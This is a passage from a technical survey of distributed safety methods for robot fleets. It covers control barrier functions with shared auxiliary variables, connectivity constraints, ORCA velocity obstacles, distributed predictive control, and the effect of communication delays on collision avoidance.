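| −3 | 0 | −2.5 | 0 | 3.125 |
| −4 | 0 | −3 | −1 | 4.5 |

The fourth column is never positive, even when y₁ − y₂ overshoots its best value of −2.

To find that value, each agent computes

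c_i = (a_i · u_nom,i + Σ(y_i − y_j) + b_i) / ‖a_i‖².

While its constraint is forcing the agent away from its nominal command, c_i is the rate at which the agent's cost would rise if its share grew. At y = 0, c₁ is 3 and c₂ is 0.5, so it is worth moving some of the burden from agent 1 to agent 2. The update rule is

dy_i/dt = −k₀ sign(Σ(c_i − c_j)),

which lowers y_i at the constant speed k₀ when c_i is too high compared with the neighbours' values and raises it when c_i is too low. With k₀ = 1, y₁ falls and y₂ rises by 1 per second. After one second the difference is −2, both c values equal 1, and the commands are the ones a central computer would have chosen.

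The same rule removes the unnecessary braking in the head-on example. Robot j's planned braking more than covers its share, so its c is negative while robot i's is positive. The y values shift until robot j's share rises from 1 to 2 m/s² and robot i's falls to zero. Until then, robot i brakes a little more than necessary, which delays it but is still safe.

### Conditions of the theorem

Tan and Dimarogonas prove that the c values agree after a finite time, and that from then on the local commands equal those of the central QP. The communication graph must be connected, meaning that messages can pass between any two agents, directly or through others. If the graph were split in two, the auxiliary terms would still cancel, but no share could move from one part to the other.

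The numbers in the constraint change as the agents move, and the theorem holds only if they change slowly compared with k₀. In the two-agent example, k₀ has to exceed eight times the bound on their rate of change. The guaranteed time to agreement is also very conservative. With k₀ = 1 and constant numbers, the guarantee is 20 seconds, but the agents agree in one second.

Two further conditions protect safety itself by ensuring that every local QP has a solution. Every agent must influence the constraint, so a_i must be nonzero, and commands must be unlimited. Real motors violate the second condition. If agent 1 could only issue commands between −2 and 2, the central optimum of −1 and −2 would still be available, but at y = 0 agent 1 would need a command of −3, so its QP would have no solution. A car-like robot nearly violates the first condition when a neighbour is directly to its side. Tan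 and Dimarogonas acknowledge that very small values of a_i can cause numerical problems, because the formula for c_i divides by ‖a_i‖².

The cancellation also depends on both ends of a link using the same y values at the same moment, which late or lost messages can prevent.

Tan and Dimarogonas ran two simulations with nine agents. In one, the constraint was a fixed set of numbers, and the agents reached the optimum within two seconds without breaking it. In the other, the agents moved towards a common meeting place while the sum of their squared distances from the origin had to fall to 9 or less. They started well outside the safe set, with h = −72. After 20 seconds, h was 0.0014 under central control and −0.00047 under the distributed method, where the agents took more winding paths. Tan and Dimarogonas suggest that the small violation came from a smoothed version of the sign function,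 or from agents that were still moving.

Each agent must also be able to compute its own a_i and b_i from its own state and its neighbours' states. *Distributed Safety Critical Control among Uncontrollable Agents Using Reconstructed Control Barrier Functions* (2026) removes this condition by having each agent estimate the others' states. It also allows for uncontrolled agents, such as pedestrians. However, every controlled agent must know the current value of h. The evidence so far comes from simulation.

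### Several constraints at once

A fleet has many coupling constraints, at least one for each pair of robots that might meet. In *A continuous-time violation-free multi-agent optimization algorithm*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2024) give each agent one auxiliary number per constraint, so the argument about cancelling terms applies to each constraint separately. Each agent sends its neighbours a y and a c for every constraint. With 100 robots and one constraint per pair, that would be 9,900 numbers. In a sparse version, an agent sends a neighbour only the numbers for constraints that involve them both. This version requires the agents in each constraint to be connected among themselves, so two robots that might collide need a direct link.

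The harder requirement is that every agent's QP, which now contains several constraints, must have a solution for every possible y. This holds if changing the command in some direction relaxes all of the agent's constraints at once. A robot can back away from neighbours that are all in front of it, but a robot between two others in a corridor moves closer to one as it moves away from the other, so some values of y make its two constraints contradict each other. Tan and colleagues name this requirement as the main limit on where their method applies.

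Nine simulated agents had to move to a new formation under two coupling constraints, which limited sums over all the agents' coordinates and did not concern collisions. The nominal controllers broke both constraints. Central control, the distributed method and a fixed split with every y at zero all satisfied them, and the formation reached its target in every case. The distributed method let the group move closer to the edge of the safe set than the fixed split did, and it changed the nominal commands much less.

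These proofs treat time as continuous, but computers exchange messages in rounds. Tan and colleagues approximated continuous updates with steps of 0.01 seconds. *Achieving violation-free distributed optimization under coupling constraints* (2024) presents a method that works in rounds. The resulting commands satisfy the constraints no matter when the agents stop exchanging messages, and the paper gives an explicit rate at which the commands approach the optimum.

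The method has also run on real robots. *Distributed Safe Navigation of Multi-Agent Systems using Control Barrier Function-Based Controllers* (Mestres, Nieto-Granda and Cortés, 2024) uses the same auxiliary numbers, called constraint-mismatch variables, for collision constraints between pairs of wheeled robots. A separate optimization process updates these variables, ideally much faster than the robots move. If the updates are too slow, the robots may not reach their goals, but the safety proof holds at any update speed, again provided every local QP has a solution.

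Three Jackal robots, small four-wheeled outdoor vehicles, drove in a triangle around two obstacles in a 4 by 9 m area. They located themselves with their own sensors and did all computing on board, so the test is stronger evidence than a laboratory test with an overhead camera. In simulation, five larger robots crossed a 20 by 30 m area without colliding. Each had collision constraints only for the two robots nearest to it at the start, on the assumption that the formation would keep it away from the others. Mestres and colleagues also report that some waypoint sequences left robots deadlocked near obstacles, and that they chose waypoints and settings to avoid this.

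### Links that appear and disappear

These methods all assume a fixed communication graph. When robots drive in and out of radio range, the sum Σ(y_i − y_j) gains or loses a term. If an agent with y = −1 comes into range of one with y = 2, its constraint suddenly changes by 3, and its command may jump.

Cheng and colleagues deal with this by giving each link a weight, which they call a truncation function, that falls smoothly to zero as the agents move apart. For two agents at distance D with radio range R, the weight is e^(−1/(R − D)) when D is less than R, and zero otherwise. With R = 0.9, the weight is 0.14 at D = 0.4, 0.007 at D = 0.7, and below 0.0001 at D = 0.8. A new link therefore starts with almost no effect on the auxiliary numbers and gains influence as the agents approach each other.

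For a collision constraint between two agents, each agent keeps one auxiliary number, and both know the rule for updating it. When the agents are out of communication range, the numbers decay towards zero at a known rate. Each agent can calculate the other's number without messages, so they still agree on both numbers when the link returns.

The weight multiplies the whole collision constraint of a pair. Multiplying an inequality by a positive number doesn't change which commands satisfy it, so the constraint applies fully up to the edge of radio range and then disappears. The weight smooths the updates of the auxiliary numbers, but it cannot by itself prevent the command from jumping. Cheng and colleagues separately assume that the commands do not jump.

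The controller runs on two time scales, with the agents moving slowly and the auxiliary numbers changing quickly enough to stay near their best values for the current positions. In the simulation, the auxiliary numbers ran on a clock 500 times as fast as the motion. A penalty on large auxiliary numbers keeps them from drifting. It also shifts the result slightly, although Cheng and colleagues treat the best commands as unchanged. With their simulation's penalty weight of 0.5, the two-agent example would settle at y₁ − y₂ = −1.67, with an objective value of 2.57, about 3% above the optimum.

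The main theorem guarantees that no two agents come closer than the minimum distance, that none hits an obstacle, and that the communication graph stays connected. It also guarantees that the agents reach their target region to within any chosen tolerance if the auxiliary numbers change fast enough and start close to their best values. Safety and connectivity do not depend on how fast these numbers change.

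All three parts assume that each local QP has a solution for every value of the auxiliary numbers. This cannot be true, because Cheng and colleagues limit the agents' commands, and under any such limit a large enough y_i − y_j makes the constraint impossible to satisfy. The proof therefore covers only runs in which the auxiliary numbers stay within a range that the motors can handle, and the theorem gives no way to ensure this. Progress towards the target is also a hard constraint in their QP, so assuming that a solution always exists rules out deadlock in advance.

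The simulation shows one run, in which five agents passed seven round obstacles and all reached a common target region. The agents were modelled as points whose velocity the controller sets directly. One link formed during the first 50 time units, and another broke by time 75 and had returned by time 250, but the graph stayed connected throughout. The run included no message delays, and there was no hardware test.

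### Staying connected as a constraint

Exchanging shares requires a connected graph, so it makes sense to treat connectedness as another safety constraint. *Haptic Shared Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) lists other group tasks that require it, such as meeting at a common point, moving as a flock and following a leader.

Capelli and Sabattini (2020), in *Connectivity Maintenance*, distinguish two ways to keep a group of robots connected. The robots can preserve every link they started with, which needs only a distance constraint for each linked pair but ties the group to its original arrangement. Alternatively, they can let links break and form as long as the group as a whole remains connected. Capelli and Sabattini built a CBF for the second, more flexible approach and tested it in simulations of several tasks.

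Such a CBF needs a measure of how well connected the whole group is. The usual choice is λ₂, the second smallest eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian matrix. Row i of this matrix has the number of agent i's neighbours on the diagonal, −1 for each neighbour and zeros elsewhere, so multiplying the matrix by the list of y values gives the sums Σ(y_i − y_j) in the local QPs. The smallest eigenvalue is always zero, and λ₂ is positive if the graph is connected and zero otherwise. For three robots that are all linked to one another, λ₂ is 3. For three in a chain it is 1, and if the chain breaks it is 0.

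Some earlier methods made robots move to increase λ₂. *Nonsmooth Control Barrier Function Design of Continuous Constraints for Network Connectivity Maintenance* (2021) points out that this can be too restrictive, since a group that always tries to be better connected cannot spread out. A CBF lets λ₂ fall as long as it stays positive. Cheng and colleagues use h = λ₂ − 0.1 and count only links shorter than 0.8, although the radio range is 0.9, so that the constraint acts before the group loses any link it depends on.

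λ₂ has no well-defined gradient where it equals the next eigenvalue, as it does for three fully linked robots, whose eigenvalues are 0, 3 and 3. The 2021 work uses a generalized CBF that allows for this and keeps the commands continuous. *Matrix Control Barrier Functions* (2025) extends the theory to barrier functions whose values are matrices, and tests it by keeping a group connected in simulation and with quadrotors.

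The other problem is that λ₂ depends on the positions of all the agents, while each agent receives messages only from its neighbours. Cheng and colleagues assume that every agent always has the current value of the connectivity function and its gradient. They point to algorithms that estimate both through repeated exchanges between neighbours, and assume the estimates are accurate enough. If an estimate is too high, the group may become disconnected while its agents still compute a positive margin, and the missing links then prevent them from correcting the error.

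A group may not need to be connected all the time. In *Verifiably Safe Decentralized Control via Event-Triggered Topology Switching* (2026), agents work without contact while their estimates of one another are good enough. Each agent monitors a local certificate that bounds the effect of its estimation error on safety, and reconnects when the certificate approaches its limit. Once the errors have shrunk again, neighbouring agents disconnect together. This reduces communication, but agents must be able to restore a link when they need one.

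## Velocity rules and distributed predictive control

A barrier condition applies only to the present moment, so a robot that satisfies it now may have no permitted command one second later. Two other families of methods use predictions of future motion. Velocity rules are based on what would happen if every robot held a given velocity for the next few seconds. In distributed model predictive control (MPC), each robot plans a short trajectory and sends it to its neighbours.

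### Half of the change for each robot

A velocity obstacle is the set of velocities that would lead to a collision within a chosen time horizon τ if no robot changed course. *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* (Shen, Ou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 works, classes velocity obstacles among the classical local planning methods. Jur van den Berg and colleagues published the best-known version for groups, optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA), in 2011.

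Let Δ be the vector from robot i to robot j, w = v_i − v_j their relative velocity, and D_s the minimum distance, as before. After t seconds at constant velocity, the robots are too close if ‖Δ − tw‖ < D_s, which means that w lies inside the disc of radius D_s/t centred at Δ/t. As t grows from zero to τ, these discs of forbidden relative velocities shrink and move towards the origin, and together they fill a cone with a rounded tip.

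The two robots in the earlier example are 3 m apart and approach head-on at a closing speed of 3 m/s, with D_s = 1 m. With a horizon of 2 seconds, they could avoid the cone by slowing to a closing speed of 1 m/s, a change of 2 m/s. Steering past each other takes a total change of only 1 m/s, made up of 0.94 m/s of relative sideways speed and a 0.33 m/s reduction in closing speed. ORCA picks the smallest change, u, and each robot makes half of it, so each slows by 0.17 m/s and moves aside at 0.47 m/s. In an exactly head-on meeting, passing on the left takes the same change as passing on the right, so the robots need a common convention. If one turned to its left and the other to its right, their sideways movements would cancel out.

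Let n be the unit vector that points out of the cone at the nearest point on its edge. Robot i may then choose any velocity v with

(v − v_i − u/2) · n ≥ 0,

and robot j any velocity v with

(v − v_j + u/2) · n ≤ 0.

Subtracting the second inequality from the first shows that the new relative velocity lies beyond the tangent to the cone at that point. The cone is convex, so it lies entirely on the other side of the tangent, and the robots stay at least D_s apart for the next τ seconds if they hold their new velocities. Wang and colleagues' split of the collision constraint relies on combining inequalities in the same way.

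Each neighbour adds one such line. The robot considers only velocities that are within its speed limit and on the allowed side of every line, and picks the one closest to its preferred velocity. This problem has only two unknowns. The robot needs no messages from its neighbours if its sensors can measure their positions, velocities and sizes.

In a crowd, there may be no velocity that satisfies every line. ORCA then chooses the velocity that minimizes the largest violation, and the guarantee no longer holds. A designer can prevent this by measuring u from zero velocity instead of the current velocity. Standing still then satisfies every line, because two stationary robots cannot collide, but a dense crowd may stop completely.

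### Robots that cannot change speed at once

The ORCA guarantee assumes that a robot can switch to any velocity instantly. If two robots drive at each other at 3 m/s each, with a horizon of 0.5 seconds, ORCA does not constrain their velocities until they are 4 m apart. By then, they can no longer avoid a collision if neither can accelerate at more than 2 m/s² in any direction. At constant velocity, their centres would coincide after two thirds of a second. In that time, each robot can move at most 0.44 m away from its constant-velocity path, so their centres would be at most 0.89 m apart.

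With a horizon of 2 seconds, the robots would react at 13 m and have plenty of room. But a long horizon rules out velocities because of collisions that would never happen, since most robots in a crowd change course within 2 seconds. Car-like robots cannot move sideways, so they can only approximate the velocity that ORCA selects, and designers commonly increase the safety distance to cover the difference. Luis, Vukosavljev and Schoellig (2019), in *Online Trajectory Generation with Distributed Model Predictive Control for Multi-Robot Motion Planning*, note that ORCA and its variants have run on various robots that move in a plane. ORCA also relies on the neighbour to make the other half of the velocity change.

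### Plans that neighbours can rely on

Model predictive control (MPC) repeatedly plans a short stretch ahead, carries out the first step and plans again. The plan can include acceleration limits and steering geometry, which a plan that assumes constant velocity leaves out. With several robots, each plan must also avoid the other robots, even though they are all planning at the same time.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Robot Trajectory Planning with Feasibility Guarantee and Deadlock Resolution*, solve this by building the constraints from the previous plans. At every step, each robot sends out the rest of its last plan, with the final position repeated once to keep the length the same. For each future step, a pair of robots places a dividing plane halfway between the two positions announced for that step. Each robot must plan to stay on its own side, at least half the minimum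 distance from the plane. If two robots in an aisle announce positions of 4 m and 6 m for some future step, the plane is at 5 m. With a minimum distance of 1 m, one robot must plan to be at 4.5 m or less at that step and the other at 5.5 m or more.

The planner checks positions only at the time steps, so Chen and colleagues enlarge the minimum distance D_s to √(D_s² + h²v_max²), where h is the length of a step and v_max the top speed. With steps of 0.1 seconds and a top speed of 1.5 m/s, this adds about 1 cm to a minimum distance of 1 m, enough to maintain that 1 m between steps.

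Robots can also plan one after another in a fixed order, each treating the plans of those before it as moving obstacles, as in *Iterative Convex Optimization with Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance among Polytopes* (2026). The first robot plans as if it were alone, and the last has to wait for all the others. A third option is for the robots to exchange several rounds of messages per step until their plans approach the best joint plan. If the exchange is unfinished, the plans can break the shared constraints, as can happen with barrier filters. Liu (2025), in *Distributed model predictive control without terminal cost under inexact distributed optimization*, tightens the constraints so that the plans satisfy the original ones in every round.

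### Why a plan exists, and how it can be lost

A planner is recursively feasible if finding a plan now guarantees that it will also find one at the next step, and therefore at every later step. The usual proof is to show that the rest of the robot's old plan, with one step of standing still added at the end, is always a valid next plan.

In Chen and colleagues' design, this fallback works for three reasons. Every plan ends at zero velocity, so the robot can remain where the plan ends. The dividing planes come from the announced plans, so those plans automatically satisfy the new constraints. And each robot is exactly where its last plan predicted. Without the stop at the end, a car could plan to drive for two seconds at 25 m/s towards a stationary lorry 51 m away. The plan would contain no collision, but by the time the lorry came within the planning horizon, the car could no longer brake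 in time.

Recursive feasibility does not ensure liveness. *Distributed Motion Planning for Multi-Robot Systems under Topological Constraints* (2026) proves recursive feasibility using similar dividing planes and a condition on the end of each plan. It leaves stability and convergence for further analysis because they are harder to prove.

Limited radio range can also break the guarantee, because a robot cannot constrain its plan against a neighbour it has not yet heard from. In *Anytime Plug-and-Play Control with Contract-Based Distributed MPC*, Bodmer, Saccani and colleagues (2026) therefore confine each plan to a region around the robot's current position, sized so that the regions of two robots out of contact never overlap. If the radio range is 10 m and robots must keep their centres 1 m apart, each region can have a radius of 4.5 m.

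This is still not enough, because the region moves with the robot. Suppose a robot plans to drive 1 m forward and then reverse to a point 4.4 m behind its start. The whole plan is inside the region at first, but once the robot has driven forward, the end of the plan is 5.4 m away and outside the new region. The plan then no longer satisfies the constraints, and there may be no other plan that does. Bodmer and colleagues instead limit the length of every step in the plan. The limits never increase along the plan and add up to at most the radius of the region, so the remaining steps cannot leave it.

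These limits also cap the robot's speed. Bodmer and colleagues used 15 steps of 0.05 seconds in their tests. With those steps and a radius of 4.5 m, equal limits allow 0.3 m per step, or 6 m/s. They got higher speeds by giving the first third of the steps half of the total distance, which in this example raises the cap on the next step to 9 m/s.

The same construction lets robots join or leave at any moment without permission. If two robots have just come within range of each other, their regions did not overlap one step earlier, so their old plans cannot collide and both can continue with them. If a neighbour drives out of range, its constraint disappears. Earlier schemes needed permission and preparation. *Reconfigurable Plug-and-play Distributed Model Predictive Control for Reference Tracking* (Aboudonia, Martinelli and colleagues, 2022) describes a scheme that first redesigns the controllers,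 then goes through a transition phase, and can reject a request to join.

Bodmer and colleagues tested their method with up to eight simulated cars and with two to six real 1:28-scale cars on a figure-eight track, where some drove in the opposite direction. To avoid overly cautious driving, each car computed both a safe plan and a fast plan that ignored the other cars, and the two plans had to share the first command. No cars collided in the six-car test, but this is weaker evidence for the theorem because the real cars used softened constraints so that the planner would still return a plan after a disturbance. A motion-capture system supplied the positions, and the planning ran on a desktop computer.

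### A group that can recover from a violation

The guarantees for distributed MPC so far cover only groups that start with a feasible plan. If a car approaches the end of a queue too fast, there may be no plan that satisfies all the constraints. A planner with soft constraints still returns a plan, but Ohnemus, Didier and colleagues point out in *Distributed Predictive Control Barrier Functions* (2026) that the constraint violation might then continue indefinitely. Their method guarantees that the group returns to the safe set. It extends the method in *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021), which did this for a single system.

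Ohnemus and colleagues reverse the usual sign convention, so their functions measure violation instead of margin. Each agent ℓ has a function h_ℓ that is zero in its own safe set and positive outside. The simplest way to guarantee recovery would be to require every h_ℓ to fall at every step. In a queue of cars this is often impossible, because a car that brakes to restore the gap in front of it reduces the gap behind it. They therefore require only that each agent has a command with

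h_ℓ(next state) − h_ℓ(current state) ≤ −Δh_ℓ + β_ℓ.

The required decrease Δh_ℓ is positive whenever the agent is outside its safe set. The allowance β_ℓ depends on the states of the agent and its neighbours, and the allowances of all agents must add up to zero or less. Functions that satisfy these conditions and let a safe group remain safe are called structured CBFs.

Suppose car 1 is too close to the car ahead and has a violation of 0.6, while car 2 behind it has none. Let the required decrease be a fifth of the current violation, and the allowances be −0.1 for car 1 and +0.1 for car 2. Car 1 must then reduce its violation by at least 0.12 + 0.1 = 0.22, to 0.38 or less, while car 2's violation may rise to 0.1. The total falls from 0.6 to at most 0.48. Together, the conditions for all agents ensure that the total falls at every step until it reaches zero. The total must start below a bound,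 γ_f, because the conditions only have to hold for agents whose own violation is at most γ_f.

Used directly, such functions may cover only a small set of states, so Ohnemus and colleagues apply them at the end of a plan of N steps. At every control step, the agents solve two optimization problems. The first finds the plan with the least violation. Each constraint gets a slack variable ξ, the amount by which the plan may exceed its limit, and the agents

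minimize Σ_ℓ (α_f ξ_ℓ(N) + ‖ξ_ℓ(0)‖ + … + ‖ξ_ℓ(N−1)‖),

where ξ_ℓ(N) bounds the value of h_ℓ at the end of the plan and α_f is a large weight. The minimum is the distributed predictive control barrier function. It is zero if the group has a plan that satisfies every constraint and ends in the structured CBFs' safe set. Ohnemus and colleagues prove that, for a large enough α_f, the minimum stays at zero once it is there, and that it returns to zero from any state within its domain. The constraints become slightly stricter along the plan, which makes the violation fall from one step to the next.

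The second problem is a safety filter. It fixes the slack variables at the values found in the first and computes the commands closest to those of the nominal controllers. The group may therefore violate its constraints only as much as recovery requires.

The group also uses the slack variables to decide whether an agent may join or leave. After a request, the affected agents recompute their structured CBFs for the new group, and the group solves the first problem once. It accepts the request if the solution meets two conditions and otherwise rejects it. First, the slacks at the end of the plan must add up to no more than γ_f, which ensures that the group will recover. Second, each agent's violations along the way must stay within a limit it sets for itself, so some agents can be more cautious than others. Adding up the slacks requires messages across the whole network, but only once per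 request. Agents can avoid this communication if each keeps its own final slack below γ_f divided by the number of agents, which is a stricter condition.

### The platoon tests

Ohnemus and colleagues tested the method in simulations of 5 and 40 cars driving in a line. The cars had to keep a gap of 0.5 to 1.5 m and a speed of 0.5 to 1.5 m/s. Every nominal controller commanded a constant acceleration of 10 m/s², twice what the cars could achieve, and two of the cars started in contact with the car ahead. In both groups, all the cars ended up within their limits.

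In the simulation, a central solver's computing time grew with the size of the platoon, while the distributed version took about the same time at every size. However, the distributed time includes only the slowest agent's computation in each round, as if every car had its own processor, and leaves out the time needed to send messages. The agents needed 15 rounds on average to solve the first problem.

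For the hardware test, miniature race cars had to keep gaps of 0.8 to 1.4 m and speeds of 0.1 to 0.9 m/s on a rectangular track with rounded corners. Their nominal controllers had a target speed of 1.5 m/s. The filter ran 100 times a second and planned 4 seconds ahead. The leader could accelerate at only a quarter of the followers' rate, so it could not pull away from a car behind it. Three cars set off together, and a fourth approached from behind at high speed and joined after 47 seconds, shortly before it would have hit the last car. The leader left at 59 seconds, stopped beside the track, and rejoined at the back in the same way at 78 seconds. Each time a car joined, the gaps and speeds briefly went outside their limits and then returned within them.

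The hardware test shows that the recovery works on real cars with an imperfect model, but it did not test distributed control, because a central solver computed all the commands. Ohnemus and colleagues had also switched off the two checks for joining. Both checks would have passed when the cars joined, but the cars had not met one of the protocol's assumptions, so the formal guarantee did not apply. They argue that ordinary distributed MPC would have found no plan in this situation, but they did not run it for comparison.

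In a platoon, the gap to the car ahead is part of each car's own state, so the minimum gap is a constraint on one agent. The method does not yet cover coupling constraints, such as the one between two warehouse robots that meet at a crossing.

### Comparisons with barrier filters

Robots can save a lot of time by sharing plans. Luis and colleagues compared distributed MPC with buffered Voronoi cells, a method that needs only current positions and starts each robot's plan inside the region closer to itself than to any neighbour, minus a safety buffer. In simulations, drones that shared plans constrained their movements only where the plans predicted a collision, and they reached their goals in about 50% less time. More than 90% of trials succeeded with 30 palm-sized drones in 18 m³. Luis and colleagues also used the method to fly 20 real drones, with one computer planning for all of them.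 However, its collision constraints are soft, so part of the speed comes from giving up a guarantee that the drones won't collide.

A barrier filter can account for future motion without optimizing a whole plan. Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026), in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, define the safety margin by predicting a backup manoeuvre, as for the robot and the wall. Here the manoeuvre is for every car to brake to a standstill along its route. Braking is then always a permitted command, so the filter is recursively feasible. They tested it on ten learned driving policies that often caused collisions. The simulations had 16 cars at a roundabout and 12 at an intersection, with 60 one-minute runs for each filter.

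| Filter | Collisions per km | Forced braking per 1,000 vehicle steps | Cars reaching their exit per second | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | – | 0.87 | – |
| Barrier condition for the next step only | 0.61 | – | 0.91 | 8.0 ms |
| Brake whenever the nominal command is unsafe | 0 | 65.7 | 1.18 | 12.3 ms |
| Braking prediction, one central computer | 0 | 7.4 | 1.21 | 80.6 ms |
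| Braking prediction, each car for itself | 0 | 3.3 | 1.20 | 12.6 ms |

With the filters that looked only one step ahead, every collision followed a step where the QP had no solution. Predicting motion until the cars stopped eliminated the collisions and added less than 5 ms of computing time, assuming one processor per car. The usual equal split of the constraint between two cars was inexact over a time step of 0.1 seconds. In 4 of 60 runs it led to states from which the predicted braking was no longer safe, though no collision followed. Xu and colleagues replaced it with a split based on both cars' movements relative to the same dividing line. Their guarantee requires cooperative cars, an exact model and messages without delay, and the simulation met all three conditions.

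*A Capability-Aware Backup-Recoverability Filter for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Navigation* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a similar check to a barrier filter. The method mixes each robot's command with a braking manoeuvre, keeping as much of the original command as still allows a safe stop. In simulations with 30 robots of five types, robots came closer than the required distance in 86% of trials with the barrier filter alone and in none with the added check, but the share of robots that reached their goals fell from 90.2% to 85.6%. Nearby robots also have to agree on the mixture. When each chose its own, 26 of 50 trials contained commands that passed each robot's own check but failed when combined. In a test with five real robots, the filter prevented a collision that occurred without it.

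Neither of these tests included ORCA or distributed MPC, so no single experiment compares all the methods. The differences in how much they communicate are clearer. ORCA and a fixed split of the barrier constraint need hardly any messages. Xu and colleagues' cars broadcast their state and route once per step. With Bodmer and colleagues' settings, a car sends each neighbour 16 planned positions 20 times a second, or 640 numbers per second, which is little for a modern radio. Ohnemus and colleagues' method would need far more communication. If it needed 15 rounds per solution at 100 solutions a second, neighbours would have to complete 1,500 exchanges a second for the first optimization problem alone.

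Few experiments show whether real networks can support such rates. *Cooperative distributed model predictive control for embedded systems* (2024) describes hovercraft on an air-hockey table that solved a joint planning problem by exchanging messages with their neighbours. It also notes that this kind of control has rarely been tested with one computer per robot.

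## Late, lost and outdated messages

The proofs for barrier filters and shared plans assume that each agent knows its neighbours' current positions or receives their plans on time. But radio messages take time to arrive, and some never do. The staleness of an agent's latest information about a neighbour, written τ, is the time since that information was current.

Two robots approach each other head-on at a combined 3 m/s. Each can brake at 2 m/s², and they must stay at least 1 m apart. If both use current positions, the filter of Wang and colleagues begins to brake them when they are 3.4 m apart. If each robot instead uses the position that its neighbour reported one second ago, the filter computes a distance of 3.4 m when the real distance is 1.9 m, because the neighbour has driven 1.5 m since then. The greatest safe closing speed at 1.9 m is 2.7 m/s, so the robots have left the safe set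 before the filter first makes them brake.

Late messages can also leave agents computing with different values of the auxiliary numbers. In the two-agent example, suppose y₁ − y₂ has reached −2, but a message from agent 1 is late and agent 2 still uses −1.5. Agent 1 then chooses −1 and agent 2 chooses −1.75, so u₁ + 2u₂ + 5 is 0.5 and the commands violate the shared constraint. Under Tan and Dimarogonas's rule, each y changes at the constant speed k₀, so an agent could allow for the delay by tightening its constraint by k₀τ for each neighbour.

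### How much delay a swarm tolerated

*Where Delay Compensation Belongs in a Decentralized Mean-Field-Game Swarm* (Mikołajczyk, Rostkowski and colleagues, 2026) simulated groups of 25, 50 and 100 drones flying through a gate 2.31 m wide towards a shared goal. The drones moved in two dimensions at up to 8 m/s. They took turns on one radio channel, and the others could measure a drone's position only during its turn. Each turn lasted 5 ms, so a full round took half a second with 100 drones, and position measurements became older as the group grew. Each drone's safety filter was designed to keep it at least 0.70 m from its neighbours, and two drones touched at 0.30 m.

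No drone collided when a round took 125 ms or less. With rounds of 250 ms, 7% of the drones collided in the group of 25, 48% in the group of 50 and 95% in the group of 100. Without the delay but with the same measurement noise, no drones collided at any group size. The steep rise is partly an artefact, because drones that collided kept flying and could hit others.

A rough calculation gives the right order of magnitude for the limit. The filter has 0.40 m to spare, and drones that collided were closing at 4 to 5 m/s, which covers that distance in 80 to 100 ms. The observed limit was somewhat higher, partly because the information is on average only half a round old. The simulation also drew new measurement noise every 10 ms, whereas a real receiver keeps the same error until the next measurement. When the researchers simulated this constant error, the limit for 100 drones fell to between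 75 and 100 ms.

Raising the safety distance from 0.70 to 0.90 m, the obvious remedy, increased the share of drones that collided from 48% to 72% in the group of 50. The drones crowded in front of the gate had no room for the wider spacing, so the filter more often found no command that met its constraints and had to relax them, mostly where the drones were packed most tightly.

Predicting where each neighbour is now worked much better, if the prediction was good enough:

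| Position used for each neighbour | Drones that collided: 50 drones, 250 ms rounds | 100 drones, 500 ms rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Last measurement | 48% | 100% |
| Straight line through the last two | 84% | 100% |
| Straight line fitted to the last four | 3% | 83% |
| Small neural network | 0% | 9% |
| No delay, same noise | 0% | 0% |

Two measurements are too few because their noise causes a large error in the estimated speed. Predictions also have errors. With 50 drones and 125 ms rounds, the network caused a few collisions where the uncorrected filter had none, so Mikołajczyk and colleagues recommend using prediction only when rounds are too long for the filter to work without it.

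Learned controllers have the same weakness. Ballotta and Talak (2024), in *Safe Distributed Control of Multi-Robot Systems with Communication Delays*, found that a controller trained without delays can become far less safe when messages arrive late. They add a predictor that receives a neighbour's last known states and their age, and train the predictor and controller in turn. This made the robots significantly safer in simulation, but guaranteeing safety requires a bound on the prediction error.

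### Every place the neighbour could be

The reachable set supplies that limit. Suppose a neighbour reported position p and velocity v, and its acceleration can never exceed u_max. If it kept its velocity, it would now be at p + vτ. At a time s after the report, its velocity can differ from v by at most u_max·s. Adding up these differences from s = 0 to s = τ gives the greatest possible distance from the predicted position:

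r(τ) = ½u_max τ².

The neighbour must be inside a sphere of this radius around the predicted position. With u_max = 5 m/s², the radius grows as follows:

| Staleness | Radius |
|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0.025 m |
| 0.5 s | 0.625 m |
| 1 s | 2.5 m |
| 5 s | 62.5 m |

Using the reported velocity greatly reduces the error over short times. For a car at 25 m/s and a message 0.2 seconds old, it cuts the error from 5 m to at most 0.1 m. This bound holds only if the car's acceleration or braking stays within u_max. A car that brakes at 8 m/s² can be 4 m from its predicted position after one second, outside the 2.5 m sphere.

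The two machines' clocks must also agree. If the receiver misjudges the age of a message by 10 ms, its prediction for the same car is off by 0.25 m, which is more than the radius at 0.2 seconds.

Book and Bradley (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent Pursuit with Preemptive Communication via Reachability-Based Control Barrier Functions*, build a safety filter around this sphere. Their agents are drones, called pursuers, that chase other drones and must not hit one another. Pursuer i uses the margin

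h = ‖p_i − p̂_j‖² − (r(τ) + d_safe)²,

where p̂_j is the predicted position of pursuer j and d_safe the minimum distance. If h is not negative, pursuer i is at least r + d_safe from the predicted position. Pursuer j is at most r from it, so the two are at least d_safe apart wherever j is inside the sphere.

As with the robot and the wall, the commands are accelerations, which do not appear in dh/dt, so Book and Bradley apply the barrier condition twice. They define ψ = dh/dt + a₀h and require dψ/dt ≥ −a₁ψ, with positive constants a₀ and a₁. This keeps ψ from becoming negative, which in turn keeps h from becoming negative. The requirement is linear in the acceleration, so the problem is a QP apart from the limit on total acceleration. Staying within sensor range of the target is a soft constraint in the same problem.

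### What the theorem leaves to the network

The theorem guarantees that no two pursuers come closer than d_safe, but three of its conditions deserve a closer look.

One condition is that ψ must not be negative when a message arrives. Book and Bradley prove that h is not negative then, since the real distance was at least d_safe all along, but they assume the same for ψ. If a message shows that a neighbour which was hovering a second ago is now approaching at 1.5 m/s, the sudden change in dh/dt can make ψ negative even though it was positive just before.

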